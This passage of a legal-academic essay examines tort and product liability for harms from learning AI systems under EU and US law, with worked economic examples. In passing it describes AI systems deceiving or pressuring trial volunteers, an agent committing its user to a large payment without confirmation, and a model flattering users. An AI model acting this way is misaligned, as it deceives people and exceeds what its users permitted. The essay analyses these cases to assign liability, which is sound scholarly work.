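The manufacturer that can send updates has few arguments left. It would struggle to argue that no existing method could have predicted the habit, because a simple test of whether the robot keeps the stairs clear would have revealed it. If it had sent a fix that the grandmother carelessly refused to install, a court could reduce her damages. If her son had refused it, the court could reduce them only if she was legally responsible for him.

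The other manufacturer will say that in January 2027 the robot had never put anything on the stairs. The grandmother's best reply is that the robot was defective from the start because its designers let praise override safety. She could also argue that the manufacturer never lost control. Under the Directive, control includes authorising someone else to modify the product, and a company that sells a robot for families to train has arguably authorised the changes those families make. On that reading, manufacturers could rarely use the defence for products that learn from their owners, so a court may hesitate to accept it. The argument about the original design is safer and fits recital 32 better.

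### Ten years from which date?

An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Under Article 17 of the Directive, the right to compensation also expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A new ten-year period begins if the product is substantially modified, but smaller updates don't change the deadline.

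Izquierdo Grau argues that a ten-year liability period starting from the first sale is poorly suited to products that keep learning, because they can develop new defects long after that. He also points out that the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life, so it seems odd for liability to end sooner. He argues that the manufacturer's control justifies liability, since a company with control can correct faulty data or improve the algorithm. He would therefore start the ten years when the manufacturer loses control.

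His remedy, which is weaker than his diagnosis, is to reach this result by reading Article 17 together with the rule that courts judge a product as it was when control ended. But the end of control is not one of the starting dates listed in Article 17, so the change would need new legislation. A company that supported its products indefinitely could then also face claims indefinitely. The European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, had suggested a narrower exception for machine learning, which the EU did not adopt. Under that exception, the ten-year limit would have applied only if the manufacturer proved that the defect was already in the product when it reached the market.

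Izquierdo Grau acknowledges that ten years may be long enough in practice, because technology becomes obsolete quickly and insurers need a limit. That is probably true of most chatbots, but less so of cars, medical devices and domestic robots. He also confines the rule on continuous learning to generative AI, which seems to be a mistake, because Article 7 covers "any ability to continue to learn". A generative model can stay fixed after release, and a robot can keep learning without generating text or images.

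Restarting the period after a substantial modification helps only if a court can identify one. If the robot's new habit in January 2029 qualifies, claims expire in January 2039 instead of January 2037. But learning often happens gradually. If each week of learning raised the risk of an accident by 0.5 per cent, the risk would be about 68 per cent higher after two years, although no single week's change would look important. The definition compares a product with its original performance, which suggests that a court could treat the changes together as one modification, but it would still have to choose a date for that modification.

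The reference to the first risk assessment causes a stranger problem. If the manufacturer predicted in 2027 that the robot might start storing things in new places, the change may not count as substantial, and the original deadline would stand. A manufacturer that failed to predict it could be held liable for two more years. Careful prediction should earn some reward, but an earlier end to liability for a danger the manufacturer knew about is an odd one.

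### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had also proposed a law to help victims with claims outside the product rules. Its *AI Liability Directive* (2022) mainly covered negligence and other fault-based claims, for any type of victim or damage. The Commission argued that AI systems are so complex and opaque that victims might find it impossible or too expensive to identify who was at fault and prove what the fault had caused. It chose presumptions that a defendant could rebut instead of reversing the burden of proof, which it feared would discourage innovation.

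Its most important provision, Article 4, divided causation into two steps. A careless act affects what an AI system does, and this then injures somebody. According to the text published by EU Monitor, a court would presume the link between the defendant's fault and the system's output, or its failure to produce one. The claimant still had to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the output had led to the damage. It also had to be reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output. McCormick (2022) explains in *New EU liability rules on AI* that the defendant must have broken a duty "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred". That condition limits liability much as section 29 of the American Restatement does, by tying the harm to the reason the conduct was careless.

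Suppose the care home with the medicine-reminder system is in the EU, and the law requires its staff to check the reminders every day and report faults. The staff stop checking, and after a wrong reminder a resident receives a double dose and suffers a bleed. The care home did not make the software, so the product rules do not normally apply to it. Under the proposal, the resident would have had to prove that the staff broke their duty and that the wrong reminder caused the bleed. The court could then have presumed that proper checks would have prevented the reminder, leaving the care home to show otherwise. Without the proposal, the resident has to prove under national law that the checks would have prevented it.

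The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no foreseeable agreement. It also promised to consider a revised proposal or another approach, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Poland, which chaired the Council of national governments in early 2025, had wanted to continue work on the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, but the withdrawal became official that October. The announcement came shortly after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), thinks his criticism may have influenced the decision, but says the proposal was already in trouble.

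According to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different member states. In 2022 the Commission had justified the proposal as a way to prevent such differences. Virkkunen had a point, since the proposal relied on vague conditions and left each country to define fault. But withdrawing it leaves the national differences in place and drops the proposed common rules on proof.

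Frattone expects victims to lose more than businesses. Companies and people with purely financial losses cannot use the product rules. An injured person whose claim fails because the defect was undiscoverable may also have to rely on national fault law, where the presumption would have been particularly useful. She acknowledges that, for systems the AI Act does not class as high-risk, the proposal applied the presumption only if proof was excessively difficult. The proposal also excluded damage caused by a human decision where the AI had only given advice, even though people often follow such advice without much scrutiny.

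Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in a debate on 22 October 2026. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the withdrawal on "a big reluctance by the Council". Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, said that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. But Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate that Act, has pointed out that its fines can punish a company without compensating anyone it has hurt.

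## Proposals to adapt foreseeability to AI

The European Union dealt with unpredictable software mainly by making manufacturers strictly liable for it. Writers who want to keep negligence have to answer an older objection, that foreseeability cannot work for machines that learn. Curtis Karnow, a California lawyer who later became a judge, raised it in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996). He imagined networks of programs, written by many people, that would combine and adapt to solve a problem. If such a network caused an accident, he argued, a court could not sensibly pick out one program or programmer as the cause, or say that anybody should have foreseen the result. He suggested a registry that would certify and insure programs and pay victims without examining fault. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) reports Karnow's view that robots'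 actions are not legally foreseeable, and proposes a compensation fund instead.

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) repeats the charge that emergent behaviour makes a manufacturer's foresight "tenuous", while users have too little control to take the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called the result a "responsibility gap".

The argument has two premises:

- Nobody can predict what a learning system will do.
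- A court can hold a defendant liable in negligence only for harm that a reasonable person could have predicted.

If both are true, careless developers will escape liability whenever their systems behave strangely enough. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that a recent California statute, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a complete defence. But a developer can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, so California courts must also consider whether the foreseeability test lets careless developers escape liability.

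### The case for leaving the law alone

Maarten Herbosch, in a 2025 article summarised by Abungu, argues that courts require only that a reasonable developer or user would have foreseen the category of harm. He concludes that negligence needs targeted refinements for AI, not a replacement. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, makes the same point by comparing a model's erratic behaviour to the flaming rat in *United Novelty*, an unusual cause of a familiar kind of accident.

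This is a fair account of the law after *Hughes*, but it does not settle how the harm should be described. The developer will cite *Doughty* in response, and Herbosch's "category" is as flexible as the Privy Council's "kind".

Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, disputes the premise about prediction, arguing that words such as "autonomous" and "unpredictable" make AI sound too much like a person and mislead lawyers about whether existing rules are adequate. AI harms people only through applications that other people design and use, so the main difficulty is the long chain of human decisions between conduct and injury. For example, a court could judge the decision to retrain the care home's medicine-reminder system on staff ratings without a theory of machine autonomy. But the chain is still hard to trace, and learning after release lengthens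 it by adding everyone whose feedback changed the system.

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) makes a technical version of her argument in discussing lawyers who file court papers citing cases that a chatbot invented. The paper argues that if such inventions can be calculated from a model's architecture and input, they are a foreseeable engineering risk. But negligence depends on what a competent developer could do, and no competent developer may be able to calculate an outcome before release even if it is calculable in principle.

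There is some evidence that judges are coping with disputes involving AI. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* describes a July 2026 study of 559 American federal court opinions in which AI figured in the parties' arguments. The courts mostly relied on existing law. That is reassuring about the disputes they have seen, but the best known, *Garcia* and *Benavides*, did not depend on what a system had learned after release.

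### Who made the system unpredictable?

Abungu accepts that AI agents can surprise their developers, but blames the developers for it. The argument starts from abstraction, the engineer's practice of describing a component only by what goes in, what comes out and how the two are related. Andrew Selbst and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine, whose engineer considers the water and beans but not where they come from.

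Developers of deep-learning systems abstract in a similar way when they specify a goal and let training find patterns that achieve it. They could use rules or simple decision trees, which people can read, but choose opaque models because these are more accurate and can do more. Developers also choose to give systems autonomy. In reinforcement learning, they define a reward and let the model find its own strategy for earning it. Abungu concludes that a company should not escape liability because of unpredictability it accepted in exchange for performance.

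Abungu argues that ignoring known risks when designing a system is a choice, even if all capable models are opaque. This answers the objection that the unpredictability comes from the technology. Abungu also says that spending on interpretability (research into how models work inside), which some cite in companies' defense, mostly repairs a problem the companies have already created. The whole industry builds models this way, but that does not by itself excuse a company, because courts have long held that an industry's custom can be careless.

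The answer about custom is sound, but the answer about opacity is overstated. Nobody can build a useful chatbot from a decision tree, so a chatbot's developer could choose only between an unpredictable chatbot and no chatbot. Abungu nearly concedes this by calling the risks of abstraction "inseparable from the benefits". If they are inseparable, the argument supports making developers pay for a risk they profit from, which is the usual case for strict liability, but it does not show that they could have foreseen any harm.

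The argument is stronger for learning systems, because their developers could realistically keep the same model and update it less often, or test each update for longer before releasing it. A developer that releases a new version every five hours is therefore choosing to know less about each version than it could.

Mukherjee and Chang argue more narrowly in *Operational Agency* (2026) that a developer cannot call an outcome unforeseeable if its own system could have predicted it, just as a drug company cannot call a side effect unforeseeable if its clinical data predicted it. This is convincing when the system's logs recorded the danger, but much less so when the model would have described the danger only if someone had asked, because a model trained on the medical literature could describe almost every danger in medicine.

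### Opening the courthouse door

Abungu would use the argument about abstraction to change the law of duty, under which a judge can end a case before a jury hears it. At this stage, states such as Oregon effectively presume that the harm was foreseeable, and Abungu would not change their rule. In states that follow the Restatement, such as Iowa and Nebraska, Abungu would limit policy exceptions to extraordinary situations such as a threat to national security. The main change would be in states such as New York, where judges examine the particular facts. Judges there would have to find that a personal injury was foreseeable if it was caused by the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent that the defendant developed.

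In Abungu's example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. At present, the developer could argue that the error came from an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and a New York judge might dismiss the claim. Under the proposed rule, the family's claim would reach a jury, but they would still have to prove breach, causation and scope. The rule would apply only to personal injuries, and only to agents that work with little or no human oversight.

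The obvious objection is that this category covers nearly every injury in which an agent did something wrong or somebody misused it, so foreseeability would no longer limit duty. Abungu replies that juries would still apply foreseeability to breach and scope, where a developer could show that it had tested carefully or that the particular injury was too strange to foresee.

Abungu gives the same reply to an objection from Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, who say that negligence without foreseeability demands too much of people and produces no extra care, because nobody can guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu says that the proposal moves foreseeability to a later stage without abolishing it, that compensating injured people matters as well as preventing accidents, and that developers might respond by choosing more transparent designs.

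These replies are adequate for duty, but the difficulty returns at the scope stage. The jury in the hospital case would have to decide whether the harm was "a scheduling error" or "an interaction between a planning algorithm and a data environment", and Abungu gives it no rule for choosing. The proposal leaves scope unchanged because juries already seem to treat both sides fairly. Yet if developers should not benefit from unpredictability they created, it is hard to see why they may rely on it before a jury but not before a judge. Abungu acknowledges that this argument also applies to scope.

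The practical effect would also vary by state. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway found that a general risk of harm created a duty under existing Florida law. In New York, the change could matter a great deal even to claimants who might lose at trial, because a claim that will reach a jury settles for more.

### Weil's stricter rule

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would broaden the test at the scope stage. A developer that should have anticipated the general risk would be liable even if nobody could have anticipated the specific harm. He also thinks negligence will miss some of the most dangerous failures. If harm comes from emergent behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, a claimant cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan quotes him in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as saying that "negligence doctrine has no purchase"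 in such cases. Weil would therefore treat developing the most advanced systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, with strict liability for the harm it causes.

His proposal for punitive damages deals with disasters too large for any company to pay for. A developer that would go bankrupt either way has little financial reason to fear a larger disaster more than a smaller one. Weil would make it pay in advance, when a smaller accident reveals the danger. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when it cannot find enough volunteers honestly, deceives or pressures people into taking part. Suppose they suffer losses of $2 million, and that releasing a system with this fault also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. The developer would pay the $2 million plus

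$100 billion ÷ 10,000 = $10 million

If the chance were one in a million, the extra payment would be only $100,000. The proposal's main weakness is that a court would have to choose between such figures with very little evidence.

Strict liability also leaves the question of scope open, because a court would have to say what kind of harm makes advanced AI abnormally dangerous. If the answer is "harm from misalignment", Weil's rule is as broad as Abungu's and applies at a stage where it determines who pays.

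Ramakrishnan disagrees that negligence cannot reach unpreventable failures. If a developer knows that its model may do something dangerous that nobody can rule out, releasing it anyway can be careless. Courts already apply this reasoning to medicines. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended its model's dangerous behaviour by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. They argue that they took reasonable precautions. (OpenAI did plead unforeseeable use in the case about Adam Raine's death, but that concerned what he did with ChatGPT.)

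A court can review the decision to release, as Ramakrishnan says, but a jury might reasonably decide that a very useful system was worth releasing despite a small remaining danger. The person it injured would then receive nothing. Weil would compensate that person. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes account of public benefits that a developer cannot charge for, and he fears that strict liability would discourage useful releases. They disagree more about who should bear the losses from a reasonable decision than about what developers can foresee.

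### Carelessness inferred from a malfunction

Ramakrishnan would make it easier for claimants to prove breach. If a model encourages a user to commit suicide, or confirms the delusions of someone who is plainly psychotic, the claim should go to the jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could then find for the claimant, but would not have to. A judge might go further and make the developer prove that it took reasonable care.

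American courts already draw such inferences from accidents that do not normally happen without negligence, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). Many states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests defining a malfunction in an AI model either as behaviour that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or as behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety. Either definition would help claimants who cannot find an expert witness, since many people who understand these models have worked for the companies that make them or depend on those companies for access.

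He reasons that such behaviour usually means one of two things. Either the developer left out a precaution that would have revealed the danger, or it knew of the danger and released the model anyway. But it may also be that the developer tested carefully and existing tests missed the fault. How likely that is depends on how much difference care makes. Suppose that careful and careless developers' models are equally widely used, and that a careless developer's model malfunctions in this way four times in every million conversations. If a careful developer's model does so once, the probability that a given malfunction came from a careless developer is

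4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80 per cent

If careful testing reduces the rate only to three, the probability is 4 ÷ (4 + 3), or about 57 per cent. A malfunction is therefore good evidence of carelessness only where known precautions work well. A fault that persists for three months after an update is also much stronger evidence of carelessness than one that appears in the first hour, because the developer has had three months of records in which to find it.

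The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would judge developers by results instead. Under his standard, as described in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all the people and machines that do the same task. A court could apply this standard without looking inside the model or asking what anyone foresaw. Suppose that nurses and rival systems injure an average of five patients in every 100,000 with wrong reminders, and the care home's system injures four. The care home's system is reasonable, even if the accidents it causes are bizarre. A resident whom it told to take a lethal dose would lose under Diamantis's standard but might win under Ramakrishnan's, because no user expects a medicine reminder to recommend a lethal dose.

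### Would more care have helped?

A claimant who has proved carelessness must still show that it made a difference, a requirement lawyers call "tortious-aspect causation". Weil thinks this requirement will defeat many claims, because with an opaque model it is hard to prove that running a skipped safety test would have stopped the release or led to a safer version.

Ramakrishnan replies that American courts often relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. Where a company gave no warning, for instance, many courts presume that the injured person would have followed one. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain decided not to search for a missing sailor because nobody had seen him for more than five hours. The sailor might well have drowned before anyone noticed his absence, but the court awarded full damages. Ramakrishnan also cites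 Calabresi's rule in *Zuchowicz* and the asbestos cases. Juries usually give a single verdict on the whole claim, so strong evidence of carelessness can make up for weak evidence of causation.

He adds that strict liability would leave much of the uncertainty in place. If a child with a mental illness died after talking to a chatbot, a court would still have to decide whether the chatbot was responsible. If judges could no longer consider the developer's carelessness, they might dismiss more of these cases.

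This describes American courts well, but it does not combine easily with his rule on malfunctions. A claimant who relies on the malfunction alone has not identified a precaution, so a jury cannot consider whether one would have worked. Such a claimant also lacks the strong evidence of carelessness that persuades judges to be generous about causation. Someone who can prove that the developer skipped a particular test is in a much better position. The reply also depends partly on American juries. English judges decide most negligence claims without a jury and give reasons on each element, and in *Clements* the Supreme Court of Canada refused to relax causation for a single careless defendant.

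Ramakrishnan worries as well that liability may discourage developers from looking for dangers, as does Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*.

### Dividing the blame

Yao agrees that there would be a duty of care if courts accepted that misalignment is foreseeable in general. Yao objects, however, that this would not divide fault among the developer, the deployer and the user, because all three could have foreseen the same general danger.

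Yao takes one example from a March 2026 *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Anyone might have foreseen that an agent could overspend, so foreseeability does not indicate who should pay.

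Yao would have courts use the log to find the step that caused the harm, then ask whether it served the user's goal, whether the user had permitted it, and whether the agent should have asked first. The sponsorship served Heyneman's goal, but the agent committed him to a large payment without confirmation. The developer or deployer might therefore be liable for leaving out a spending limit or an approval step. Heyneman would share responsibility if he had knowingly let the agent spend money at its own discretion. When an agent abandons the user's goal altogether, Yao would relieve the user of liability and hold the developer strictly liable. If a company kept no proper log, a court could draw an inference against it.

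The rule for abandoned goals draws on employment law, where an employer is usually not liable for what an employee does on a "frolic" of their own. This comparison explains only why the user should not pay. Yao uses product liability to argue that the developer should, so that part of the rule depends on courts treating AI agents as products.

Logs leave a larger gap when a system learns after release. The care home's log would show that the system told a resident to take two doses at once, but not why it had started to merge reminders. It did so because of months of ratings, perhaps from many homes, and the developer's decision to train on them.

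*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, is more useful here. It describes a "foreseeability gap" between the unusual errors that AI makes and legal categories that assume foresight, and would base liability on the reason for the failure. Developers would have to record the provenance of each part of their work, meaning where it came from. A court might then blame the developer if it had given staff ratings too much weight, the care home if its staff had entered false ratings to silence the reminders, or the publisher of the underlying model if the fault was already in that model.

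That replaces a question about an imaginary reasonable person with one that experts can investigate, but they may not find a single answer. OpenAI had all its own records of the GPT-4o update and still concluded only that several changes had probably combined to make the model flatter people. A reason may also involve no fault. Users' thumbs-up ratings contributed to the flattery, but the users had done nothing wrong. A court would still need a standard of care to decide which reasons should lead to liability, and that standard would include foreseeability. *Locating fault for AI harms* (Fraser and Suzor, 2025) keeps foreseeability as part of the standard, and applies foreseeability and reasonable care across the whole chain of companies that build and use a system.

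### Is it anybody's wrong?

Some philosophers of law have a more basic doubt about relaxing foreseeability. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* explains that, under the theory of corrective justice, tort law makes a wrongdoer repair the harm done to the person wronged. Pinchas Huberman argues in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (2021) that when a machine has learned its own behaviour, nobody may be able to trace the harm to a wrongful act by its designer, manufacturer or user. Relaxing foreseeability would then make developers pay for misfortunes rather than wrongs. There may be good reasons to make them pay, but those reasons support a compensation scheme, not tort liability.

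Abungu would answer that designing an unpredictable system for the sake of performance is the wrong, and Ramakrishnan that releasing one can be. On either view, the decision must have been unreasonable towards the person injured. Abungu also cites Keating's view that avoiding physical harm takes priority over providing benefits, because an injury damages a person's ability to lead an independent life. If that is right, a developer cannot justify endangering one person simply by the convenience of many others, and more releases will count as wrongs. Some releases still will not, so Huberman's problem remains for a developer that took every precaution it had a duty to take. The problem is smaller for learning systems, because a court can judge each update as a new decision.

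### How close this comes to increased risk

A broad foreseeability test excludes so few harms that other parts of the claim must limit liability. Under several of these proposals, courts would in practice consider whether the developer's conduct made the harm more likely.

| Proposal | What foreseeability would still exclude | How close it comes to an increased-risk test |
|---|---|---|
| Herbosch's foreseeable categories | Harm outside a recognised category | Depends on how broad the category is |
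| Abungu's rule on duty | Almost no personal injuries at the duty stage, and unusual ones at the scope stage | Close for duty, unchanged for scope |
| Weil's broad scope with strict liability | Only harm outside the general risks of advanced AI | Close |
| Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule | Whatever a jury finds too remote | Close for breach, because a malfunction is evidence only if carelessness makes malfunctions more likely |
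| Yao's interaction types | Little by itself | Not close, because control and permission decide who pays |
| The ICML paper's reason for the failure | Little by itself | Closer to but-for causation |

The two tests can still lead to different results, as a variation on the Sugar Notch accident shows. Suppose a care home's booking agent has learned that early taxis get better ratings and starts sending them ten minutes before the time staff request. A tree falls on one of the taxis and injures a resident, who would have been safe had the taxi come at the requested time. The broad category covers this accident because it is a personal injury caused by misalignment. An increased-risk limit would exclude it because trees are no more likely to hit early taxis. A jury applying the broad test would probably refuse damages as well, but it would need a reason from outside the category, most naturally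 that the agent's error made no difference to the risk.

They can also differ when an update makes a system safer overall. Suppose an update reduces wrong doses from ten in every 10,000 reminders to four, and one of the four is a new kind of error that injures a resident. A wrong dose is foreseeable, so the broad test leaves the developer liable if it was careless. An increased-risk limit also leaves it liable if it skipped a check that would have caught the new error, because a properly checked update would have caused only three wrong doses. Under Weil's strict liability, however, the developer's care is irrelevant, so the update cannot be compared with a properly checked one. The developer could argue that the update reduced the risk of a wrong dose by 60 per cent compared with the previous version. The resident would answer that the risk of this particular error had risen from zero. The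 result of an increased-risk test therefore also depends on how broadly the risk is described.

However broadly courts read foreseeability, it cannot replace proof of causation in the way that increased risk did in *Fairchild*.

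## Which test makes alignment investment pay

Economists judge a liability rule by the precautions it leads people to take. A company that cares only about money will buy a precaution if it costs less than the damages it avoids. A rule therefore works well if the company's saving in damages equals the harm that the precaution prevents.

Suppose many care homes now use the medicine-reminder system. It sometimes tells residents to take the wrong dose, a well-known danger, and the resulting injuries cost an average of $400,000 a year. Retraining also gives the system habits that nobody expected. Most recently, it began sending reminders at night, when residents confirm them fastest, and some residents fall on their way to the medicine cabinet. Injuries from such unexpected habits cost another $200,000 a year on average. Residents also suffer the same kinds of injuries from other causes. Nurses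 and pharmacists cause $600,000 of wrong-dose injuries a year, and falls and similar accidents with ordinary causes, such as poor lighting, cost $300,000.

The developer could pay staff to review the system's logs every week and correct any faults. The reviews would cost $250,000 a year and halve the system's share of both kinds of harm. They would prevent $300,000 of harm a year, so society would gain $50,000.

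### How much of the harm should count

Assume that the developer is strictly liable and that experts can tell which injuries its system caused. If it must pay for all of them, the reviews cost $250,000 and cut its yearly damages from $600,000 to $300,000, so it buys the reviews. If a foreseeability test excludes the novel harm, the reviews cut damages only from $400,000 to $200,000. That saving is less than the reviews cost, so the developer doesn't buy them.

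Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, expresses the general point in symbols. If a company spends *x* on care, and the probability of an accident that does harm *h* is then *p*(*x*), the total cost to society is

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

A strictly liable company that pays *h* after every accident it causes bears this total, so it chooses the level of care that is best for everyone. If courts leave out some of the harm, the company's total is smaller and it takes too little care. As Ben-Shahar explains, Shavell showed in 1980 that strict liability must cover at least every situation in which more care would reduce the harm.

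An increased-risk limit meets that condition here. Skipping the log reviews makes both wrong doses and night-time falls more likely, so the developer remains liable for both and saves the full $300,000 by doing the reviews. The limit would exclude only harm that the reviews do not make less likely, such as harm from the falling tree in *Berry*, so the exclusion does not reduce safety.

Liability can also be too wide. Imagine that the developer had to pay for the $900,000 of harm from other sources as well. The reviews would still save it $300,000, because they have no effect on nurses' mistakes or poor lighting, so its reason to buy them would be the same. But it might abandon the business. If the system earns $1 million a year before the cost of reviews and injuries, a developer that pays only for its own harm keeps

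$1,000,000 − $250,000 − $300,000 = $450,000

A developer that also pays the other $900,000 loses $450,000 a year. Shavell calls such liability "crushing". The developer would withdraw a useful product, and the nurses' mistakes and the poor lighting would still hurt people.

Very wide liability can also lead a company to spend too much on care, if it can escape that liability by causing no harm at all. Shavell gives the example of a factory that must pay for cancers it did not cause, but only if it pollutes. The factory might install excessively expensive equipment to eliminate the last trace of pollution. Similarly, the reminder system's developer would spend $1 million to prevent all $600,000 of the harm it causes, if that also freed it from liability for the other $900,000.

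The need to count the whole harm also explains the fragile-victim rule, which seems to contradict the economists' case for foreseeability. Suppose half of all injured residents lose $10,000 each and the other half, who are unusually frail, lose $50,000 each, for an average of $30,000. If courts awarded the frail residents only that average but awarded the others their actual losses, average damages would be $20,000, and a developer would take too little care. According to Ben-Shahar, William Landes and Richard Posner conclude that courts should award either the average to everyone or full losses to everyone.

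### When nobody can tell whose harm it was

Experts may be unable to say whether the system or something else caused a particular injury. The system causes 40 per cent of each type of injury: $400,000 of the $1 million in wrong-dose injuries and $200,000 of the $500,000 in falls and similar accidents. No resident can win on those figures under the more-likely-than-not rule. The developer pays nothing with or without reviews, so it has no financial reason to buy them. The wrong-dose injuries its system causes could rise to $600,000 a year, half of the new total, without the developer having to pay for any. Economists call this problem "recurring misses".

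*Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability* (Shavell, 1983) uses another example to show that the rule can also encourage too much care. A company creates a 30 per cent risk of an accident costing $1,000, and natural causes create a 10 per cent risk of the same accident. The origin is unclear in two-thirds of the company's accidents and half of the natural ones. An unclear accident is then 80 per cent likely to be the company's, so the company pays for all of them, and its expected damages are $350. If a precaution cut the company's risk to 6 per cent, an unclear accident would be only 44 per cent likely to be the company's. The company would then pay only for accidents that were clearly its own, an expected $20. It would save $330 by preventing $240 of harm, so it might buy the precaution even if it cost more than $240.

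Courts could instead accept increased risk in place of proof of causation and award full damages, as the Supreme Court did in *Sienkiewicz*. The reminder system's developer would then pay for all the harm, $1.5 million without reviews and $1.2 million with them. Reviews would save the developer $300,000, which equals the harm they prevent. But its damages would include $900,000 for harm the developer did not cause, which under strict liability might drive it out of business.

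Proportional liability avoids both problems. If a company causes harm *p* and other sources cause *c*, its share is *p* ÷ (*c* + *p*). Multiplying that share by the total harm, *c* + *p*, gives *p*, which is the harm the company caused. For wrong doses, the developer would pay

without reviews: 40 per cent × $1,000,000 = $400,000

with reviews: 25 per cent × $800,000 = $200,000

Its damages for novel harm would fall from $200,000 to $100,000 in the same way. As in *Sindell*, only the total would be correct.

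This works only if the court recalculates the share after the developer improves its system. If the share stays at 40 per cent, the developer pays 40 per cent of $1.2 million, or $480,000, and the reviews save it only $120,000. The other $180,000 goes to whoever pays the remaining 60 per cent. Market-share liability has this defect because it sets shares by sales, which don't reflect how safe each product is. Ben-Shahar reports a similar result by the economist Anthony Marino, who showed that each company in such a scheme would leave some safety work to its rivals.

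The recalculation must be fairly accurate. The reviews are worth buying only if the developer's damages fall below $350,000, or about 29 per cent of $1.2 million. If a court set the improved system's share at 35 per cent instead of 25, the reviews would be a bad investment.

Proportional liability also leaves the problem of scope unsolved. If the court divides damages correctly but still excludes novel harm, the developer saves only $200,000.

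| Rule under strict liability | Damages without reviews | Damages with reviews | Saving | Worth $250,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause provable, all harm counts | $600,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| Cause provable, novel harm excluded | $400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | No |
| Cause unclear, more-likely-than-not rule | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |
| Cause unclear, full liability for increased risk | $1,500,000 | $1,200,000 | $300,000 | Yes, if the developer stays in business |
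| Cause unclear, proportional with recalculated shares | $600,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| Cause unclear, proportional with shares fixed at 40 per cent | $600,000 | $480,000 | $120,000 | No |
| Cause unclear, proportional with recalculated shares, novel harm excluded | $400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | No |

David Kaye defended the more-likely-than-not rule in 1982 because it minimizes courts' expected error. If a defendant is 40 per cent likely to have caused a $100 injury, awarding nothing has an expected error of $40, because there is a 40 per cent chance that the court should have awarded $100. Awarding $40 has an expected error of $48, because it underpays the victim by $60 in four cases out of ten and overpays by $40 in the other six. Shavell replies that people care about being injured and being compensated, and much less about whether a company paid for the wrong injury. Kaye's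 approach would let every manufacturer of a cancer-causing drug escape liability if none had sold more than half of it.

Proportional liability would also cost more to run. Shavell expects more people to sue, each to sue more companies, and the parties to argue over exact percentages. He therefore does not recommend it for ordinary accidents, whose causes are usually clear, but thinks it may be worthwhile where causes are often uncertain, especially for environmental and health risks. Harm from software that advises people who are already ill probably belongs in that group, while a delivery robot running someone over does not.

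### The same reviews under negligence

Under negligence, a court must decide whether the developer was careless to skip the reviews. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Grady points out that Hand compared the cost of one particular precaution with the harm it would have prevented. Here, the reviews would have cost $250,000 and prevented $300,000 of the $600,000 in harm, so the developer was careless to skip them.

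But courts count only foreseeable harm when they apply the formula. If the novel harm does not count, the reviews would have prevented only $200,000 of relevant harm at a cost of $250,000, so the developer acted reasonably in skipping them. It then pays nothing, even for the wrong doses. Under strict liability it would still have paid $400,000, so excluding novel harm costs residents more at the breach stage. A resident's best answer is again that log reviews exist to catch unexpected faults.

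Suppose the court accepts this and requires the reviews. A developer that carries them out owes no damages, and what a careless developer owes depends on how the court treats causation. In 1989, Marcel Kahan gave the example of a stadium that needs a ten-foot fence but has a nine-foot one. The owner is liable if a ball clears the fence at nine and a half feet and hits somebody, because a ten-foot fence would have stopped it, but not if the ball clears it at twelve feet. Many economists had assumed that a careless owner pays for every injury.

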